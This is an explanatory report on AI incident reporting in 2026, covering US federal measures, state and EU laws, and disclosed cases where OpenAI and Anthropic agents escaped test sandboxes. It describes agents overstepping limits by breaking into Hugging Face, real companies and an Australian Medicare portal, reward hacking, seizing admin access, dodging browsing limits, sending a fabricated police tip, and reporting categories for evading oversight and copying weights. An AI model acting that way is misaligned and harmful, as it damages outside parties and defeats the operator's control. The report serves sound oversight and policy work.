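# Government-Led Incident Reporting and Public Findings for Advanced AI

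## AI incident reporting and the present rules in the United States

AI incident reporting means telling people outside the company that runs an AI system when the system has caused harm or got past a safeguard. Airlines and computer security teams have used formal reporting systems for decades, but developers of advanced AI in the United States mostly have not. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that the companies now decide how, when and what to report. The federal government began to press for firmer reporting practices in the autumn of 2026. By early December it had made one public demand, published one technical guide and collected pledges from six companies. None of these creates a legal duty to report.

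### Incidents, near misses and agents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, behaviour or use causes harm or breaks a control meant to prevent harm. Controls range from the absence of a network connection to a written instruction. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. For example, if an AI system keeps trying to reach a server it has no permission to use and a firewall stops it each time, nobody is harmed, but another firewall might fail to stop it. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near misses are worth collecting because they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. A large enough collection can also show which alarming test results rarely lead to harm.

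The events that led the federal government to act in 2026 involved AI agents. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI model connected to software, called scaffolding, that lets the model act. The software gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation, and the model produces a command, such as opening a web page or running a program. The software carries out the command and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it, and it can run for hundreds of steps without a person looking at any of them.

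An agent's failures differ from product defects. A badly made brake part tends to fail the same way in every car from the batch, and an engineer can remove and examine it. An agent given the same instruction twice may take two different routes, and the harmful route may appear only once. An agent may also cause harm while working very well, by pursuing the goal it received along a path that nobody thought to close. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, accordingly advises developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The best evidence of what happened is usually the record of the agent's steps, which the developer usually holds.

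A control incident originates with the AI system itself, whereas a cyber incident involves an intruder attacking a system. NIST and its co-authors define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant, "uninstructed" actions that breach the limits its operator set on the task or undermine human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. For example, an Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice visa form but submitted applications through the State Department's real one, although nobody had broken into the model or told it to do that.

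An event can be both a control incident and a cyber incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instruction. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' own examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making financial transactions without authorisation. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them (prompt injection), the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

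Some months earlier, NIST staff had classified AI incidents more broadly in a set of workshop slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The slides divide incidents into attacks on AI, where the AI is the "object", and harms from misuse or malfunction, where the AI is the "subject". The second category includes a criminal who uses a model to help build a bioweapon and a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, neither of which would normally be a control incident. The autumn guidance therefore covers only one part of what people mean by an AI incident, though it is the part that existing cybersecurity practice fits worst.

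Even the narrow term "control incident" is not quite settled. The National Security Agency (NSA) co-wrote the guidance, and its press release describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under the guidance itself, an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A developer working from the press release could reasonably leave out an agent that escaped its limits but stayed inside the company's own test network, even though a reporting system should capture such events early.

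### How information travels, and the steps of a reporting system

Information about an incident can leave a company in three ways. Private disclosure is an unpublished report to a government, an affected party or other companies. Company publication is the developer's own public account, whose scope and wording the developer chooses. Public findings are an account of what happened and why, published by a body other than the developer. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, routinely issues public findings.

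Private disclosure covers different activities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at a NIST workshop, defines information sharing as a continuous exchange of safety knowledge in several directions, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Information sharing can work among companies that trust one another, while incident reporting needs an authority to receive the report and some agreement on which events qualify.

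A complete system has six steps:

1. Detect. Somebody has to notice the event. With agents this can be slow: by Hoefer's account, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and Anthropic detected it only in late September.
2. Report. The developer tells a body that can act on the information or compare it with other reports.
3. Protect the reporter. A candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor could find this as valuable as a safety engineer would. If the law sets no limit on such use, companies have a reason to write less.
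4. Investigate. Someone reconstructs the event and its causes from logs, tests and interviews.
5. Publish. The investigator issues an account that other developers and the public can use.
6. Change practice. Developers alter their systems, and someone checks that the alteration works.

The United States has parts of the first two steps in place for AI. Developers mostly control the later steps, and federal measures so far have not changed that.

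### The federal steps, from 2025 to December 2026

Federal policy on AI incidents begins with the AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. In the passage that Raunak and Cihon reproduce, the plan calls for the government to extend existing incident response practice in the public and private sectors to AI, so that a failing system does as little damage as possible to critical services. It assigns NIST to work with industry on standards, response frameworks and technical capabilities, including the "fly-away kits" that response teams carry to a site. The passage is about containing damage and does not call for anyone to investigate causes or publish them.

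NIST took up the task with a workshop on 14 May 2026, where Raunak and Cihon proposed updating cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI and writing new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the resulting report on 2 November. Well over a year after the Action Plan, the report still lists updating NIST's main incident response guideline as future work, along with information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

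On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order "to replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order directs agencies to use the new term in official communications. Federal documents therefore now use "SI" where most other writers use "AI". The change of name does not imply a change in which systems the documents cover.

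On the same day, the government reached a separate agreement with the industry, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, usually called the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it. Most of them are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes four points, which centre on internal controls, oversight staff with real power, outside audits and review by an independent committee of the board. That description does not include a duty to report incidents. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The lack of enforcement was deliberate policy. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that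 the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

A few days later Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. As Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the Force has no statutory authority, meaning Congress has passed no law that gives it powers of its own.

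On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other episodes, the Force nevertheless issued what sounded like an order that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders wrote, calling it "a critical national security obligation". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the move a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

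The demand's legal force is unclear and probably slight. The statement cites no statute. It relies on the government's general responsibility for security and on a memorandum of understanding with the leading labs, presumably the accord, which Trump had described as a moral commitment. It addresses all AI companies, although only six had signed anything. It also doesn't define an incident, set a deadline more exact than "immediately", or name an office to receive reports, all of which companies would need to comply consistently. Curi and colleagues add that the Force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalty for refusing would be.

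The Force turned to some of these gaps at its first formal meeting on 15 October. It adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael was assigned to build a system through which labs would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safety rules) and other problems. The meeting also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects. According to the White House account that Stan relays, the participants discussed no new laws or rules, so there was no sign that anyone would have to use Michael's reporting system.

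The next day, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, published the most detailed federal text, a set of ten key practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. The practices cover each stage of handling an incident, from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. For preparation, the agencies advise developers to limit each agent's access to what its task needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, build ways to shut it down quickly, and rehearse for incidents. Hoefer's summary of the later stages includes tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis, and stronger controls before the system resumes work.

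The guide's three reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The first two are private disclosure and the third is company publication. No practice on the list assigns an outside body to investigate an incident and publish its own account. The guide leaves each organisation to set up its own severity scoring and defers a common approach to future work, so two developers could follow it and still grade the same event differently. The whole guide is voluntary, though the agencies "strongly encourage" adoption, according to the NSA's release.

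In November the Force proposed that agencies limit regulatory liability for companies that report, to encourage reporting, as described in Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. On 3 December, officials met the six signatories and set deadlines for the accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The last commitment is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the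 White House wording carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These commitments may well help with detection, since a company with a monitoring team and an auditor should notice more incidents. They do much less for reporting, because none of them obliges a company to tell the government or anyone else what the team or auditor finds.

### What is binding

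The executive order binds federal agencies on terminology. The accord, its December deadlines and the key practices are voluntary. The 9 October demand is presented as compulsory, but the Force has identified no law that makes it so. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as deadlocked and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation.

Companies that ignore Washington can still face consequences. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes an interview in which Michael promised to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that do not cooperate. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies over deceptive promises, so a public pledge could in principle carry some legal weight if a company breaks it. Duball noticed, however, that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that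 would deal with misuse of AI. Such pressure can probably get a company to talk to officials after a serious incident. But it is a poor basis for a uniform system, because it depends on who holds office and how they feel about a particular company, and developers cannot look up in advance which events they must report.

A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's systems can also face a lawsuit under general law, as OpenAI already does. California, some other states and the European Union have binding rules on reporting AI incidents. A developer can therefore be required to report an event to a state government that the federal government has only asked developers to report.

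## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

Between July and October 2026, the public learned of four sets of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI or Anthropic acted on other people's computer systems without permission. In the first, the victim noticed the intrusion before the developer did. In the others, the developer found the incidents in its own records, usually weeks or months later, and then had to decide whom to tell and how much to say.

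### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It ran them without some of the safeguards its released products have, so that it could measure their full ability. The test took place in a sandbox, an environment that should have no open connection to the internet. According to the technical report OpenAI released in August, agents found a way onto the internet on 8 July and went looking for the answers to the test. By 13 July they had broken into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and had copied four private code repositories.

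Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation of the same event.

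OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity in its own network, but the connection to the activity at Hugging Face emerged only through the exchange between the two companies. Readers first learned this from the technical report of 26 August.

The later report is also much less flattering to OpenAI, which is to the company's credit. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated the missed warnings as the main news. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service.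 The responders shut the service down and applied fixes, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents accessed the internet again a day later.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, or finding an unintended way to score well on a task. Some of the test tasks were impossible, the models were very persistent, and messages from other agents drew them further off course. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

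Some questions remained open. The passage on 27 June records the staff's advice but not their reasoning. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents, in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. One affected company appears only as "Organization 1". But OpenAI did bring in the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own report.

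### The intrusions in Anthropic's records

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement and, by its own account, because of it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Staff stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and by 24 July they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and tried to notify the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

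The tests asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular it did, and it attacked real systems. In the most serious case, Claude entered the systems of a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another case, it published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour it was available.

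The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was inside a real system but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but persuaded itself otherwise. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic noted that this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but acknowledged that three incidents are too few to establish it.

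Anthropic regarded the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is defensible, since a person gave Claude false information about where it was. But it is also the view most favorable to the product, and it does not fit Opus 4.7's conduct very well.

In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic staff found a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed, which included a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the intrusion on 9 September. By then the company had widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found nothing else of "similar or worse severity".

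In a first letter, Rep. Casar and other members of Congress asked Anthropic to release the logs and to give a timeline of each incident by 24 August, including when the company learned of it (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, according to Casar's office, they called Anthropic's unwillingness to supply the information "deeply concerning" and asked for a report as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's July account places the earliest intrusion in April but does not date the others, name the organisations, or mention notifying any government body.

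### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic published its next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It groups the cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier intrusions.

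Two of the form submissions drew most of the attention. Claude filed 20 non-immigrant visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them when the applications came to light, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

In the other case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description of a suspect. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering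 personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms.

The fake murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went to spam, and no detective acted on it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police then criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, so the criticism applies more to the company's monitoring than to its candour.

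Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each government agency involved, and switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and acknowledged that this meant giving less detail. The police identified themselves as one of the organisations the same day. For those that stayed anonymous, outsiders can rely only on Anthropic's statement that the impact was minimal.

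### The Medicare portal

Company-led disclosure worked worst in the Australian case. An unreleased OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

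Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address where Services Australia takes security tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

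Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the gap between breach and notice at 84 days, counting from an American date to an Australian one. In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days. According to the article, OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

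Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, not OpenAI, made the breach public in late September. OpenAI apologized only afterwards (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that it should have handled its response better.

The extent of the activity took longer to emerge. Early accounts mentioned four Australian government systems, and OpenAI later reported a sixth site. By then a parliamentary committee was holding hearings, where OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised again, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

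The delay had consequences even though the direct damage was small. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face breach and the risks of agents like these. Agents from the same company, OpenAI, had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier, but the company told no one in Australia until nearly seven weeks after the notice.

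### How long each step took

The table lists the dates side by side, using the latest possible date where the exact day is uncertain. The Medicare intervals may be off by a day because of the time difference.

| Case | Event | Developer's detection | Notice to affected party | Notice to government | Publication | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Detection to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
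| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Three Claude intrusions | From April | 24 July | 27 July | None mentioned before publication | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Fourth Claude intrusion | January | August | By 9 September | By 9 September, through publication | 9 September | 6–8 months | At most 39 days | 9–39 days |
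| Visa applications | May (1), August (19) | By 9 October | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | At most 161 days (May) or 69 days (August) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | 72 days | At most 11 days | 11 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 23 September (prime minister) | 54 days | 29 days | 42 days |

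In most rows, the longest delay was before the developer noticed the incident. Once a company knew, it usually told the affected party within days and the public within a week or two. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would therefore shorten only the smaller part of most of these delays.

The eight-day figure for Hugging Face is somewhat favorable to OpenAI. It covers the time from the break-in to the alert that started the response, but OpenAI staff had seen agents doing related things since late May. If detection means that someone at the company had seen warning signs, OpenAI detected the problem before the breach.

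Notification was unusually slow in the Medicare case. OpenAI told Services Australia after 29 days but told Hugging Face within a day. In Australia, OpenAI chose to finish its investigation before notifying the agency. Hugging Face had already gone public and was looking for the culprit, while nobody in Australia was asking, which may help explain the difference. But companies can notify victims quickly even when they are unaware of an incident. Anthropic took only three days to notify organisations that had noticed nothing.

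### What one company's publication led others to find

OpenAI's statement of 21 July led directly to Anthropic's discovery. Records of the intrusions had been in Anthropic's files since April, and the search that found them took two days. Nothing else seems likely to have prompted that search in July, since the victims Anthropic reached had been unaware of the intrusions. Similarly, the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to look back through old runs, where it found the Medicare breach. Anthropic later checked its transcripts for contact with Australian government systems and told the parliamentary inquiry that it had found no unauthorised interactions.

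In a post of a few pages in July, OpenAI called its findings preliminary and said little about causes, but the post was enough to show other labs that they should look for agents reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed. Anthropic had found its three cases, given notice of them and published them nearly four weeks before the full technical report came out. The technical report is more useful for fixing the problem because it explains which safeguards failed and why staff did not react.

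This example supports only limited conclusions. Hugging Face had also published a disclosure, on 16 July, and OpenAI read it without suspecting its own agents. The connection emerged only after an internal alert and a private exchange of evidence. Publication seems to prompt a search when readers can recognise their own set-up in the account, which OpenAI at first did not. A private warning from OpenAI to Anthropic might also have worked just as well as publication.

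The lesson Anthropic drew in July was also quite narrow, covering only hacking tests that leak onto the internet. The company stopped its cybersecurity tests and promised to monitor test records more closely, but 19 of the 20 visa applications date from August. Only in October did it respond comparably to the broader hazard that any agent tested on live websites may take actions with real effects.

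### The companies' case, and OpenAI's framework

The companies reported these incidents better than one might expect under a voluntary system. OpenAI worked out that its models had broken into another company and disclosed it publicly one day later. In August it also published a list of alarms it had ignored, which few organisations do. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that nobody else had found and that it could probably have kept quiet. Developers hold the records, so they can give an account faster than an outsider can, and they have decent reasons to withhold some details while a victim's systems remain open to attack. A company that expected punishment for every event it found would also have less reason to go through 481 million transcripts.

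OpenAI argued that rules for disclosing misalignment incidents did not exist yet. After press reports of further misbehaviour by its agents, the company said it was "past time" to define standards for when and how to share such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The reports concerned what became known as the wiki incident. OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks without disclosing it, according to Reuters reporting relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had gone through the usual security procedure because it had security consequences for an outside party, while the wiki incident had looked more like a research finding.

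The Next Web accepts that this distinction is real but disputes the claim that no standard existed. OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines for serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. That does not settle whether the wiki incident was serious enough to fall under the code.

OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. It sets out which examples of misalignment the company will report, how its disclosure process works and what each report will include. OpenAI also released six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, note that the company was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally.

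The framework is an improvement on having no process. It covers events that ordinary security practice misses, in which an agent does something alarming but no outside company is breached. However, OpenAI wrote the categories and can change them, and its deadlines are voluntary, so missing one would embarrass OpenAI somewhat but would not lead to a fine.

Using misalignment as the test could also leave gaps. Anthropic thought its July intrusions were mainly operational failures, although Claude broke into real companies. Under a misalignment framework, a developer that reasoned the same way might decide such an event was out of scope and report it through another channel or not at all.

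### What outsiders could not see

Outsiders learned of some incidents from sources other than the developers. Hugging Face announced its own breach, the Australian prime minister announced another, and journalists exposed the wiki incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions the episode.

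In most of these cases, though, the outsider needed information that only the developer had. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an email OpenAI sent, and the Philadelphia police learned of the tip from Anthropic. The UK institute is the clearest exception, because it had run the test itself and already had the records.

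Even a developer that wants to be open can only disclose what it has found. On 28 July OpenAI said that its review so far had identified no other activity as severe or large-scale as the Hugging Face breach. That may still be true, as the Medicare intrusion was smaller. But the Medicare intrusion had happened almost six weeks earlier and OpenAI did not yet know about it, so a reader who took the statement as a sign that the worst was known would have been reassured too early. Anthropic's July review similarly missed the January intrusion.

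Companies also filter their findings by severity. In September, Anthropic said it had found no other case of similar or worse severity. Readers could not tell from this whether it had found less severe cases, or how many, and a month later Anthropic published some. Anthropic itself judged how severe the cases were and decided how much supporting detail to publish.

All four cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is only weak evidence that their agents behave worst. Both companies reviewed enormous numbers of old runs and published some of what they found. The number of incidents a company publishes depends partly on how hard it has looked, so a developer that never reviewed its old runs would have nothing to disclose and would look safer than either.

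## Which events must be reported

A legal duty to report requires developers to disclose only events that fit the law's definition. The law must cover the company and the model, and the event must be of a listed kind and, under most laws, severe enough. The duty can also depend on whether the model was in training, being tested, in use inside the company or already on sale. If any of these conditions isn't met, the developer can lawfully stay silent unless another law requires disclosure.

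Five texts matter most to a developer in the United States. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act also contains a reporting duty. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) is still only a bill, which was introduced in the House on 25 June (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The federal guidance of October 2026 is not binding, but Congress or an agency could easily borrow its definitions.

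### Which developers and models

The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Companies of any size that train such a model must report critical incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges.

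The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to set thresholds, based on capability or other criteria, and to name the models and developers above them. This would let regulators keep up with the technology, but no company can tell today whether the bill would apply to it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, has no threshold.

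The EU duty falls on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act essentially applies to models placed on the EU market, so it is uncertain whether the Act covers purely internal models.

A computing threshold lets a company work out before training starts whether the law will cover its model, but it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it is unclear from public data whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach passed 10^26 operations. It also expects more efficient training to produce models below the threshold that outperform today's best. SB 53 provides for some of this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each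 year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

### What kind of event, and how severe

The federal guidance has the lowest reporting threshold, because a control incident need not harm anyone. An incident qualifies if an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The word "implicit" widens the definition considerably, because it can cover an action that the task plainly did not call for, even if the operator had no written rule against it. The word "significant" narrows the definition, but the agencies do not define it.

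The House bill lists seven categories of "reportable activity":

- (A) behaviour that suggests a model is trying to escape human control, for example by deceiving its evaluators, getting around safeguards or resisting shutdown;
- (B) theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it), credible attempts at theft, or a model's own attempts to copy its weights out;
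- (C) capabilities that could materially help hackers attack important software or infrastructure;
- (D) evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up AI research;
- (E) capabilities that could materially help someone obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- (F) certain near misses;
- (G) anything else the Secretary adds by rule.

Categories (C), (D) and (E) concern what a model can do, so a developer might have to report a model that has not yet done anything wrong. These three also require a possible serious risk or serious implications for national security or public safety. Category (A) has no such requirement and covers behaviour indicating that the model "is attempting to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or operators", or do something similar.

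California and New York set a far higher threshold for reporting. Their laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories. Stealing or tampering with model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. The third category is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's law adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

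Only the remaining category requires no harm. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Legislators chose these limits. One amendment to SB 53 confined certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a September 2025 analysis for a California Assembly committee. One odd result is that if a foreign government copied the weights of an American company's best model, the company would have nothing to report under this definition until someone got hurt. Illinois has adopted the same definition in SB 315, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), so three states now use this wording.

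The EU definition also depends on harm but covers more kinds of it. Under the Act, an incident or malfunction of an "AI system" is serious if it causes, even indirectly, one of four kinds of harm: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

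Legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished products, as the phrase "AI system" suggests, and did not change it when they later added rules for general-purpose models. Yet Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires model providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents". The mismatch matters most for hacking, because "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects.

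The European Commission has tried to fix this. Its guidelines treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and the code of practice that OpenAI signed has a similar provision. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a sensible company would take its interpretation seriously.

### Near misses

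Under the federal guidance, a near miss must have "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. What prevented the incident does not matter, so a case in which a firewall repeatedly stops an agent could qualify.

Category (F) of the House bill is much narrower. It covers an event that was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards, controls, or mitigations" of the developer. The bill's examples of such circumstances are a third party's conduct, a user who lacked the ability or intent to do harm, and other luck. The narrow scope has a decent rationale. When a firewall stops an agent, the safeguard has worked, but an escape that fails because a website happened to be down reveals a weakness that the developer has not fixed.

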